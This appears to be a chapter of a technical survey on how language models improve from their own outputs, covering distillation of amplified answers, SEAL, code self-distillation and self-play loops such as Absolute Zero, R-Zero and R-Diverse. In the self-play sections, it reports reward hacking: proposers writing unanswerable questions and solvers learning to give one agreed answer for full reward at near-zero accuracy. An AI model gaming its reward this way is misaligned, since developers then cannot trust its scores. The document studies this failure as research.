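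Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is an early example of training a model on its improved answers without the steps that produced them. A model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. It can repeat this with other principles. Anthropic then fine-tuned a model to give the revised answer directly after the original request. The extra model calls for critique and revision are the amplification. A later stage used reinforcement learning, with a model choosing between pairs of answers. People supervise by writing principles instead of labelling each answer.

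In 2024, researchers also trained Llama 2 70B Chat to imitate the answers it gave when using several slower methods. They had no answer key, so they ran each method repeatedly and kept the answers on which the runs agreed.

One task was to join the last letters of two words, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". The model got 30.0% right when it answered directly and 44.5% when it first rephrased the question in more detail. After training on majority answers from the rephrasing method, it got 98.0% right without rephrasing. It could do better than the method that produced its training data because voting removed many of the mistakes and the remaining answers followed a simple rule. Training on unfiltered answers gave 87.5%. Training on majority votes over the model's direct answers gave 69.5%, which is more than half of the total gain without any rephrasing.

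Distillation also worked well for judging which of two responses is better. The slow procedure lists criteria, scores each response against them and combines the scores, which takes five to six times as much computation as an ordinary judgement. The researchers kept only the pairs for which the procedure chose the same winner after they swapped the order of the responses. The distilled judge wrote only four tokens and agreed with human judges more often than the full procedure did.

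The model did badly when trained to answer grade-school maths questions without written reasoning. The researchers collected majority answers to 7,461 questions, removed the step-by-step reasoning and trained the model on the bare answers. A likely reason for the failure is that a model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so a two-token answer may not allow enough computation for a problem with several dependent steps. Wrong labels may also have contributed, since only 56.8% of the training answers were right. Other researchers have removed the written steps gradually, which works much better than removing them all at once but still not as well as writing them out.

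A model can sometimes learn to answer directly even when the full calculation is long. In the 2018 experiments, $X$ learned to apply a permutation up to 63 times in one call. A developer can check whether a task allows this by comparing the distilled model with the full procedure on new questions, and keep the transcripts for tasks where the gap is large.

### The teacher's text or the student's own

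In ordinary fine-tuning, the student learns to predict each token of the teacher's text from the teacher's earlier tokens. When people use the student, it has to continue its own text. If it matches the teacher on 99% of tokens, it will write a 200-token answer without departing from the teacher only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). The other 87% of the time, it ends up with text it wasn't trained to continue.

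On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write the answer and the teacher score it. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, give the standard loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;\hat{y} \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)\right], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) = \sum_v p_t(v) \log \frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

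Here $\hat{y}$ is the student's answer to question $x$. At each position $t$, $p_t$ lists the student's probabilities for the next token and $q_t$ lists the teacher's, given the same text so far. If the student gives two tokens 70% and 30% and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, that position adds 0.15 to the loss. If the student instead gives them 10% and 90%, the position adds 1.76. Developers usually compare only the student's most probable tokens, to save computation.

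Imitation gives the student a correction at every token, while a pass-or-fail reward gives it one number for a whole solution, which could be thousands of tokens long. But a reward can make the student better than its teacher, though it may also teach the student to exploit faults in the scoring.

On-policy distillation is awkward to combine with amplification because it needs the teacher's probability for each next token in the student's attempt. A group of ten model calls can produce an answer, but it doesn't supply those probabilities. One solution is to use a second copy of the model as the teacher and put helpful material in its prompt. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) mentions a method that uses expert demonstrations as this material, and an amplified answer could be used instead.

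The teacher also has to be better than the student. Feng and colleagues started with R1-Distill-7B, which scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. When they trained it to match a smaller model that scored 51.3%, its score fell to about 50%. Reinforcement learning had raised the smaller model's score from 28.5%, but the larger model also picked up its remaining weaknesses.

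They got better results by transferring only what reinforcement learning had changed in the small model. Their method aims for

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_S(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{T_{\mathrm{ref}}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $\pi_S$ is the original student, $\pi_{T_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ and $\pi_T$ are the small model before and after reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ limits how far the student moves. Suppose the student gives two solutions 60% and 40%, and the small model went from 50% for each to 25% and 75%. With $\alpha = 1$, the student's figures are multiplied by 0.5 and 1.5 and then rescaled, which gives 33% and 67%. R1-Distill-7B rose to 63.1% this way.

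The failed version is the more important result for iterated amplification, because if the amplified system does worse than a single call on some kind of question, as it did in several of the splitting experiments, imitating it will make the model worse at those questions. Developers should therefore compare the two on each kind of question before training, since the amplified system can do better on average and still do worse on some kinds.

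### Its own answers or a stronger model's

"Distillation" usually refers to a small model learning from a larger one. This provides little evidence about whether a model can keep improving by itself, because the student has nothing more to learn from the teacher once it has caught up. Many published results combine learning from a larger model with learning from the model's own improved answers, so experiments that compare the two directly are useful.

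Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, provide one. Their system, SEAL, has a model write its own training data from a new text. It works in two nested loops:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of things that follow from the passage.
2. In the inner loop, a program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
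4. In the outer loop, the original model trains on the self-edits that led to the best scores, so it learns to write more useful ones.

Zweiger and colleagues ran the outer loop twice with Qwen2.5-7B. In each round, they had the model write five self-edits for each of 50 passages and kept the best one per passage. They then tested the model on new passages, updating it either on one passage at a time or on 200 together. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

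| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, even though the passage contains the answers. Restating its content in several ways made it much easier to learn. GPT-4.1, a far larger model, wrote better material for single passages than the Qwen model did before training, but slightly worse material for 200 passages. After two rounds of training, the Qwen model's material was better than GPT-4.1's in both cases.

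Much of the improvement seems to come from writing more, and GPT-4.1 received only the basic prompt, so this result doesn't mean the small model had become better than GPT-4.1 at explaining passages. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the untrained model for a long list of implications, it reached 49.3% on single passages, higher than SEAL's 47.0%. Asking it to rewrite the passage in several ways gave 49.4%, and two rounds of SEAL on top of that gave 55.6%. The outer loop helps, but a better prompt would have achieved much of the main result with less compute.

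SEAL also depends on the passages for facts, the dataset for questions with known answers, and GPT-4.1 for marking the responses in the final test, all of which come from outside the model. The model is more accurately described as learning to present outside information to itself.

In a smaller test on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model chose settings for its own training, such as the learning rate and whether to add rotated copies of the examples. After the model was trained to make these choices, they led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before. The test used only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had picked because they knew the model could solve them with the right settings.

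### Restarting, continuing and averaging

When Zweiger and colleagues used SEAL to update a model on one passage after another, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a network learned before. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that tests each update and rejects it or scales it down if it would cause too much forgetting.

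The simplest protection is to restart training from the original model every round, as STaR and ReST-EM did. Damage to the parameters then can't build up, because only the training data passes from one round to the next. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They planted a trait in a model, such as superstitious optimism, and repeatedly trained on the model's outputs. With ordinary fine-tuning from the original model each time, the trait usually held steady or faded. They also used preference training, which rewarded the latest model's responses over the original model's. In that case, the trait often grew when each round continued from the previous round's model, but restarting from the original mostly prevented this.

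Restarting also has drawbacks. The new model retains nothing from earlier rounds unless their data is included again. In iterated amplification, the developer has to include the easy questions from early rounds every time, because the harder ones depend on them. If each of five rounds adds 10,000 examples, continuing means training on 50,000 examples in total, while restarting each round on everything collected so far means training on 150,000 (10,000 + 20,000 and so on up to 50,000). For a loop with only a few rounds, the extra training seems worthwhile.

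Christiano and colleagues continued training a single $X$ and used a slowly averaged copy of it to answer subquestions. A common way to maintain such a copy is to update its parameters $\bar{\theta}$ after every batch:

$$\bar{\theta} \leftarrow 0.999\,\bar{\theta} + 0.001\,\theta$$

If a fault shifts the student's parameters $\theta$ for 20 batches, only about 2% of the shift reaches the copy, so a brief fault doesn't immediately spoil the next training examples. The copy also picks up real improvements slowly, absorbing about 63% of a lasting change after 1,000 batches and 95% after 3,000. Averaging doesn't correct a persistent error, because the copy eventually absorbs that too.

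### Simple self-distillation for code

All of these methods improve the model's answers before training on them. Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) skipped nearly all of that step in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They sampled one program for each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed empty answers and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest without running the code or checking whether it was correct.

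On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 recent programming problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved from 42.4% to 55.3%. The other five models tested also improved, by 2.1 to 7.5 percentage points. The team explored many of its settings on the same benchmark, which could inflate the result, but Qwen3-30B-Instruct also gained 8.5 points on an older set of 374 problems.

The method relies on how the team sampled the programs. They used a high temperature, which makes less likely tokens more likely, and truncation, which discards the least likely tokens. For this model, they kept at most the 20 most likely candidates for each token, then narrowed those to the most likely ones that together covered 80% of the probability.

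Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as when the code must refer to a particular variable. At a "fork", several tokens could each begin a good solution. A low temperature avoids slips at locks but makes the model try the same approach at every fork. A high temperature produces more varied approaches at forks but also more slips at locks. Training on truncated samples lowers the probability that the model itself assigns to unlikely tokens, so it can explore at forks with less risk of slips at locks.

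In a small simulation, success required passing one fork and three locks. At each lock, the original model gave the right token 75% of the time and spread the remaining probability over 15 wrong tokens. After self-distillation, it gave the right token 94.8% of the time, and only one wrong token remained. When tokens are sampled directly from these probabilities, the chance of passing all three locks rises from 42% to 85%. At the fork, five options remained after self-distillation.

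An alternative to training the model is to adjust the temperature when using it. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-30B-Instruct, and its score only varied between 41.3% and 43.5%. They also deliberately generated bad training data by sampling at a very high temperature without truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many turned into gibberish halfway through. Training on them still raised the score to 48.1%, so a good part of the benefit can't come from learning correct programs.

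Correctness still matters for continued improvement. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports that gains from code self-distillation compounded from round to round when only programs that passed a strict execution test were kept. The gain rose roughly in proportion to the share of correct programs in the training data, from 25% to 100%. The two findings seem compatible, since removing stray tokens improves how a model uses what it already knows, while running the code adds new information about which programs work.

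Self-distillation on code alone also made some smaller models worse at other tasks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on shell commands. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on AIME 2024, often because it answered maths questions with a block of code. The two 30B models stayed within about two points of their original scores on most other tests.

### When the training pays for itself

Distillation moves the cost of amplification from each use to a single training run. Suppose amplification takes $a$ calls per question and the distilled model takes one. The developer amplifies $N$ training questions and goes through the resulting data $e$ times. Assume that all calls cost the same and that training once on an example costs about three calls, because working out the corrections takes roughly twice as much computation as producing the prediction. The training pays for itself after

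$$n^* = \frac{N(a + 3e)}{a - 1}$$

uses. With ten calls, 10,000 training questions and three passes through the data, generating the answers costs 100,000 calls and training costs 90,000. Each later use saves nine calls, so the developer breaks even after about 21,100 uses.

| Assumptions | Cost of data and training (calls) | Saved per use (calls) | Uses to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 190,000 | 9 | 21,100 |
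| Vote over eight amplified answers per training question | 890,000 | 9 | 98,900 |
| Amplified system still handles 20% of questions | 190,000 | 7 | 27,100 |
| Model writes transcripts that cost as much as four calls | 460,000 | 6 | 76,700 |

A popular service could pass any of these figures within a day, but a specialist tool that gets 50 questions a week would need eight years to reach even the lowest. The calculation leaves out staff time and any loss of accuracy.

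Distillation saves many more calls in a loop with several rounds because it stops the calls from multiplying. If each of ten calls itself required ten calls, and so on for five levels, one question would take 100,000 calls. Five rounds of training at 190,000 calls each take 950,000 in total, which is fewer than answering ten questions with the full tree. This is only useful if the distilled model's answers are close enough to the tree's, and the errors from each round of imitation add up, as described earlier.

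### What imitation can lose

The most obvious loss is the intermediate checks. In the shortest-path task, $H$ rejects any first stop that isn't directly connected to the starting point. An $X$ that trains on the final answers learns the stops that passed this check, but nothing makes it perform the check on a new question. When its answer is wrong, there is no transcript to show where the error occurred. One remedy is to keep running the amplified system on a random sample of real questions. Checking 1% of 100,000 uses takes 10,000 extra calls, a 10% increase. If the distilled model disagrees with the full procedure 5% of the time, the sample will contain about 50 disagreements to examine.

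Rare cases can disappear during filtering. Suppose 2% of training questions are of an unusual type, and the filter keeps only questions on which the amplified system's answers agree often enough. If it keeps 90% of the ordinary questions but only 20% of the unusual ones, the unusual type shrinks to about 0.45% of the data. Truncation can do similar damage, because it can remove unlikely but correct ideas along with unlikely mistakes. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem on programming tasks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@5 on the hard problems rose from 31.1% to 54.1%.

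The direction of the loss also affects how well the student learns rare continuations. Suppose a teacher gives an unusual continuation 1% of the time and the student gives it 0.01% of the time. Ordinary imitation of the teacher's text penalises this gap nearly four times as heavily as the on-policy loss does (0.036 against 0.0095), because the on-policy loss weights each token by how often the student would produce it. On-policy distillation is therefore good at correcting what the student already produces, but does little to bring back continuations it has stopped producing.

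Imitation can also remove justified doubt. A calibrated model is right on 60% of the answers to which it gives 60% probability. Suppose ten amplified answers split six to four and the developer trains only on the majority answer. The model then minimizes its loss by giving that answer 100% probability. If votes this close are right 60% of the time, a perfect imitator will be fully confident on all such questions and wrong on 40% of them. Training on all ten answers would teach it the six-to-four split, much as the Hex network learned more from the share of the search given to each move than from the single move the search chose. The majority answer may be better to show a user, but an overseer deciding which answers to check needs to know how close the vote was.

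## Self-play: letting the model set its own tasks

A training loop needs new questions as the model improves, because algorithms that compare several attempts at a problem learn nothing when all the attempts get the same score. If a model solves a problem 50% of the time, eight attempts include both successes and failures 99% of the time. If it solves the problem 99% or 1% of the time, eight attempts include both only 8% of the time. Most of the learning therefore comes from problems the model solves sometimes but not reliably, and these change during training.

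Language has no counterpart to the rules and the evenly matched opponent that AlphaGo Zero relied on. Somebody has to write each task, make sure it has an answer, find that answer and estimate how hard the task is. In self-play for language models, the model does some or all of this work. Unlike a Go player, who can't win by making the game meaningless, a model rewarded for stumping another model can cheat by writing a question with no answer.

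### Opponents, games and tasks

SPIN (2024) leaves the least to the model, because it uses a fixed set of questions with human-written answers. The model's previous version acts as the opponent and answers each question. The new version trains to make the human answer more probable and the opponent's answer less probable, then becomes the opponent for the next round. Training has no further effect once the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones, and Chen and colleagues note in their survey that SPIN provably converges to this point. The human answers therefore limit how good the model can become. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested SPIN on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, and its average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 45.3%.

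SPIRAL (2025) has a model play zero-sum text games against itself. This is closer to Go, since the rules decide who wins and the opponent improves along with the model. This training helps with other tasks only if skills such as planning ahead carry over from the games. Some seem to, since *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 47.0% for SPIRAL with the same model on the same seven benchmarks. Debate is also an adversarial language game, but a person picks the winner. If nobody wins or loses, self-play can lose direction. Chen and colleagues cite research in which long conversations between language models drifted into the same patterns whatever the topic.

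Most recent work uses a proposer, which writes tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. Both usually start from the same model. The proposer has to write tasks that are valid and suitably hard, and something has to supply the correct answers.

### Absolute Zero: Python checks the task and the answer

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used computer programs as tasks, because running a program gives a reliable answer at almost no cost. One model plays both roles:

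1. The model reads a few of its earlier tasks and writes a new program with an input. The prompt asks for something different from the examples.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it crashes, returns nothing, uses a banned package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the output becomes part of the task.
3. The model attempts the task several times. Its success rate determines the proposer's reward.
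4. Python checks the solver's answers, and the rewards for both roles update the same model.

Suppose the program reverses a list and drops the first item. The input [3, 1, 2] then gives [1, 3]. In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output. In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that fits. Several inputs can be right, such as [3, 1, 7] here, so Python runs the program on the proposed input and compares the outputs. In an induction task, the solver sees some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program. Python tests that program on pairs the solver hasn't seen, so a program that only listed the pairs it was shown would fail.

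A task can be much harder to solve than to write. Someone who can't factor numbers can still multiply 89 by 97, ask for the factors of 8,633, and know the answer. By running programs, a model can likewise write problems that have known answers but that it can't yet solve reliably.

If $\bar{r}$ is the solver's success rate, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

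The proposer gets no reward for tasks that the solver always or never solves. Among the rest, harder tasks give it a higher reward. With eight attempts per task, the reward is highest, at 0.875, when the solver succeeds exactly once.

Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. They trained several models and tested them on coding and maths benchmarks not used in the self-play. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding and from 23.9% to 39.1% on maths. On AIME 2024, it solved six of the 30 problems, up from two. Its average across coding and maths rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. This gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter version to 13.2 points for one with 14 billion.

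Absolute Zero's 7B coder model beat ORZ, the best earlier model in the comparison, by 1.8 points, although ORZ had trained on 57,000 human-selected maths questions. However, ORZ started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B rather than the coder version. When both methods started from the ordinary model, Absolute Zero averaged 46.8% and ORZ 48.6%, so human-selected questions were still slightly better, and part of the coder model's lead came from its better starting model.

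Checking outputs also doesn't constrain how the model reasons. Zhao and colleagues reported that Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote disturbing reasoning during training, and they called for work on the safety of self-play loops.

### R-Zero: a majority vote supplies the answer

R-Zero (2025) applies the idea to ordinary maths questions, which can't simply be run in Python to get the answer. It trains the proposer and the solver as separate copies of one base model, and freezes one while the other learns. The solver answers each new question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The system keeps questions on which a moderate share of the answers agree, then trains the solver to give the most common answer.

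The proposer's reward depends on $\hat{p}$, the share of answers that match the majority. Wang and colleagues give it as

$$r_{\text{unc}} = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The system subtracts a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. The rewards before that penalty are:

| Success rate (Absolute Zero) or agreement (R-Zero) | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
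| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

(Agreement can't actually reach 0%, because at least one answer always matches the most common one. Li and colleagues write the R-Zero reward as $\min(\hat{p}, 1 - \hat{p})$, which is half as large at every point.)

The bigger difference is that Absolute Zero bases the reward on how often the solver is right, while R-Zero bases it on how often the solver's answers agree. Suppose that in ten attempts, the solver gives the same wrong answer six times, the right answer three times and something else once. The true success rate is 30%, so the proposer's reward would be 0.7 under the Absolute Zero rule. Agreement is 60%, so R-Zero gives the proposer 0.8 and trains the solver to give the wrong answer. If a question is badly worded and the solver reads it one way in half its attempts and another way in the rest, agreement can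 be 50%, which gives the proposer the maximum reward.

Despite this, R-Zero worked well at first. In Li and colleagues' comparison, three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6% to 49.1% on the seven maths benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for Absolute Zero. R-Zero also raised the 8B version from 49.2% to 54.7%. It probably benefited from practising maths directly, while Absolute Zero practised on programs. R-Zero also improved the 4B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 37.4% to 51.5%.

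### How long the gains last

Li and colleagues found that two more rounds of R-Zero undid nearly all of the 4B model's progress in maths. Its score fell from 49.1% after round three to 42.9% after round five. The 8B model fell to 53.1% but kept most of its gain.

Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero on the 4B model for 15 rounds, using the MATH dataset. At several points they sampled eight solutions to each of 500 problems kept out of training.

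| | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 41.6% | 43.0% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| Pass@8 | 73.8% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.6% |
| Different correct solutions per problem | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The fall in pass@8 is more worrying because it means the model solved fewer problems even with eight attempts. A model that had only become less consistent could still find most of the answers in that many attempts. The model also found fewer ways to solve the problems it could still do. Wang and colleagues saw the same rise, plateau and decline in all six self-improvement methods they followed for 15 rounds. A system tested for only three rounds can therefore look much more successful than it would after ten.

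### False variety

Li and colleagues attribute R-Zero's decline to tasks that look varied but require the same few skills. R-Zero's penalty for similar questions compares each question only with others in the current batch, so the proposer can repeat questions from earlier rounds. The penalty also measures similarity by shared wording, using a score called BLEU, so it can miss questions that test the same skill in different words.

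For example, one question might be how many rabbits are on a farm that has 10 animals, all chickens or rabbits, with 28 legs between them. Another might be how many cars are in a car park that has 10 vehicles, all motorcycles or cars, with 28 wheels between them. The questions have few key words in common, but both can be solved with $x + y = 10$ and $2x + 4y = 28$, and both answers are 4. A solver that can do one has little to learn from the other.

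Li and colleagues measured repetition by having GPT-4o compare new questions with the most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share of R-Zero's questions that were equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%, even though the proposer was getting better at avoiding R-Zero's own repetition penalty.

Their system, R-Diverse, changes what counts as a repeat. A separate coding model translates each question into a short Python program and replaces names such as "rabbits" with plain variables. Another model turns the program into a list of numbers, so that the system can calculate how similar two programs are. The system also remembers questions from every earlier round. If $s_{\max}$ is a new question's similarity to the closest remembered one and $s_{\text{mean}}$ is its average similarity to all of them, the penalty is

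$$0.5\,[s_{\max} - 0.5]_+ + 0.5\,[s_{\text{mean}} - 0.25]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative values into zero. A question with a closest match of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 gets a penalty of 0.25. The most a question can earn for its difficulty in this system is 0.5, so a near-copy loses at least half its reward. The average matters too, because a question can differ from every earlier one and still belong to a heavily used topic.

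With these changes, the 4B model kept improving for all five rounds and reached 52.6%. The 8B model reached 56.5%. The 4B model scored 49.9% without the penalty for resembling remembered questions, and 50.8% with the penalty but without the Python translation. The share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%, so most questions were still repeats.

The tasks also got harder, and the solver got better at answering them. The solver from round one answered 55% of that round's questions correctly but only 41% of those from round five. The solver from round five answered 50.5% of the round-five questions correctly. Li and colleagues graded the answers against GPT-4o's, so the accuracy of these figures depends on how often GPT-4o was right.

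Greater variety clearly delayed the decline, but five rounds are too few to show whether variety prevented it, particularly since Wang and colleagues saw R-Zero itself peak at round four.

### Learnable information gain

Two groups have proposed a more general explanation, which both call learnable information gain. A loop can produce any amount of new text, but the solver benefits only if the text contains patterns it can learn and hasn't already learned.

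Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, measure this by asking how briefly a learner could describe the data. They look for the model $P$ that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where $X$ is the data and the search includes only models within a fixed budget of size and computation. $|P|$ is the length of the model's own description, and the second term is the information needed to record whatever the model can't predict. They treat the length of the best model's description as the learnable part.

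A model can learn almost nothing from a thousand copies of "What is 2 + 2?", which even a tiny model predicts perfectly, or from a thousand random strings of digits, which no model can predict. It can learn more from a thousand long additions, which look unpredictable until it learns to carry. How much there is to learn depends on the model as well as the data, because a pattern that a large model could learn may look random to a small one.

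Liu and colleagues estimate the learnable part by training a model on the data and adding up how much easier each token becomes to predict. If a token takes 3 bits to encode when it first appears in training and 1 bit after training, it contributes 2 bits. A random digit takes about 3.3 bits both times, so it contributes nothing.

Liu and colleagues repeated the Absolute Zero setup on a small scale and found that induction tasks contained much more learnable information than deduction or abduction tasks. During self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply without rising steadily, while the solver got worse and the proposer's tasks became repetitive. They caution that the measure of learnable information is new and that not everything a model can learn from a dataset helps it solve problems.

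Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure that can run alongside training. After each round, they fit a small language model to that round's questions and answers. They then use it to score the next round's data:

$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(\mathcal{D}_t) - \bar{\ell}(\mathcal{D}_{t-1})$$

$\mathcal{D}_t$ is the data from round $t$, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the small model's average loss per token on a set of data. If the loss is 1.2 on the old data and 1.5 on the new data, $C_t$ is 0.3 and the new round contains something unfamiliar. If the loss on the new data is only 1.21, the loop is mostly repeating itself.

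In the 15-round R-Zero run, $C_t$ reached zero at round three, one round before accuracy peaked. Across all six methods, it fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before the peak. Running every method for all 15 rounds gave an average accuracy of 39.0%. Stopping each one once $C_t$ had stayed that low for two rounds gave 46.3%, within one percentage point of choosing the best round using the test answers.

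That makes $C_t$ a useful warning, but it measures novelty more directly than it measures learning. If the small model fits the previous round perfectly, then

$$C_t = \mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}_t \,\|\, \mathcal{D}_{t-1}) + H(\mathcal{D}_t) - H(\mathcal{D}_{t-1})$$

where KL measures how different the two rounds are and $H$ measures how unpredictable each one is. A proposer that started writing gibberish would raise both parts, and $C_t$ would go up although there was nothing to learn. A round on a new but narrower topic could score zero, because the drop in unpredictability cancels the difference. The measure is therefore safest when something else has already removed the gibberish.

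### Which tasks enter the training data

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that removal matters. Most attempts to stabilise self-play adjust the rewards. The paper separated reward adjustments from the data gate, the rule that determines which tasks the solver may train on.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write Python programs (as the proposer) and predict their outputs (as the solver). They tested a gate that let a program into the training data only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, anything the system could read as a task got in. They also varied whether each reward came from the program's true output (grounded) or from the model (ungrounded). The ungrounded solver reward was the share of 16 answers that agreed with each other. The ungrounded proposer reward compared the solver's answers with the output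 the proposer claimed was right.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in an invented language with 15 operations, such as adding two numbers or choosing the larger. Every valid expression gives exactly one whole number, so no task can have an ambiguous answer.

| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python accuracy | Invented-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
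| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

Every combination of rewards worked with the gate on, including the one in which neither reward used the true output, but every Python run collapsed when the gate was off. The invented-language tests had 150 questions each, so differences of a few points there could easily be chance, but the falls to 38% and 18% are far too large for that.

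The runs collapsed in two ways. When the reward was for agreement, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 training steps it earned nearly full reward with accuracy close to zero. When the reward came from the true output, the training data filled up with programs that had no single true output, such as those that print items in a different order on each run. The solver could learn nothing from these. This second collapse didn't happen in the invented language, where such programs can't exist.

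When the solver's reward was agreement and the gate was off, the solver collapsed faster with a proposer checked against the true output than with an unchecked one. Pu and colleagues suggest that clean, well-formed tasks make it easier for all 16 answers to converge, including on a wrong answer.

They also let a fraction of the rejected programs through. Admitting 5% barely changed accuracy, from 67.4% to 66.8%, but the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 65.1% with 20% admitted but only 0.4% with 40%, so a developer watching only test accuracy would have had little warning of the collapse. A broader average over several kinds of task still looked normal at 40%, because good results on the other tasks masked the failure. Waiting until later in training to admit rejected programs didn't help either. When Pu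 and colleagues trained for 150 steps with a strict gate and then admitted 5%, accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for the run that stayed strict.

Chen and colleagues cite this study as showing that collapse is the default when either the gate or the grounding of the reward fails. But the gate mattered more than the grounding, since the gated runs survived without grounded rewards. Those runs still relied on Python, because the gate runs every program. The experiment therefore shows that using outside information to admit tasks may be enough, but not that a loop can do without such information entirely.

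The claim that no reward can replace the gate also needs a qualification. Pu and colleagues define the proposer's reward as one minus the solver's success rate, so a task that nobody can solve earns the most. Absolute Zero gives such tasks no reward. A reward like that might keep working longer without a gate, but they didn't test one.

A strict gate doesn't provide new ideas, either. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training data, and the solver stopped improving once it had used up the older ones. Loosening the gate didn't fix this. Pu and colleagues recommend adding outside tasks occasionally.

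R-Zero has no equivalent of this gate. It filters questions by agreement among answers, so an ambiguous question can pass. But it drops questions on which nearly all answers agree, which may explain why it declined over several rounds rather than collapsing within 200 steps, although nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### Bringing in documents, searches and human examples

Several systems add outside material to the loop. In SPICE (2025), the proposer reads a document and writes a question with an answer from the text, and the solver has to answer without seeing the document. The document supplies new subjects and an answer that doesn't depend on the solver's own vote. It also lets one model set questions that it can't answer as the solver, because only the proposer sees the document. The answer can still be wrong if the document is wrong or the proposer misreads it.

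Search Self-play (2025) gives both the proposer and the solver a search tool. The proposer searches for material to write a question, and the question enters training only if a model can get the intended answer from the pages the proposer found. This check can filter questions that code can't verify, but it is less strict than running Python because a language model does the checking.

R-Few (2025) gives the proposer examples from a small human-written set to guide its new questions, and trains the solver on a mixture of human and generated questions. This helps keep the subjects varied and close to what people want. But R-Few doesn't verify the generated answers, so it addresses drift more directly than errors in the labels.

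The approaches could work together. Documents or human examples can add variety when a loop's tasks are correct but repetitive, and a better gate can help when they are varied but ambiguous. A more capable teacher can also provide both benefits, as in Socratic-Zero (2025), where a separate fixed model writes questions aimed at the solver's weaknesses. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Socratic-Zero brought the 8B model to 56.1% on maths, slightly below R-Diverse's 56.5%, so most of the teacher's benefit there may have come from variety.

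Attaching a collection of documents may not be enough. Liu and colleagues argue that the texts in a fixed collection are too hard for the solver early in training and routine later on. They want the proposer to look for material that matches the solver's current failures.

Wang and colleagues tested something close to this. Once their loop had stopped producing new information, they fitted one small language model to the questions the solver got right and another to those it got wrong. They then added outside questions that were unfamiliar and looked more like the second group. This raised the 4B model's maths average from 53.6% to 55.7%. Adding the same number of questions chosen at random or by difficulty worked less well. The model had already completed self-play, so this is fairly direct evidence that a closed loop leaves out things that a modest amount of chosen data can supply.

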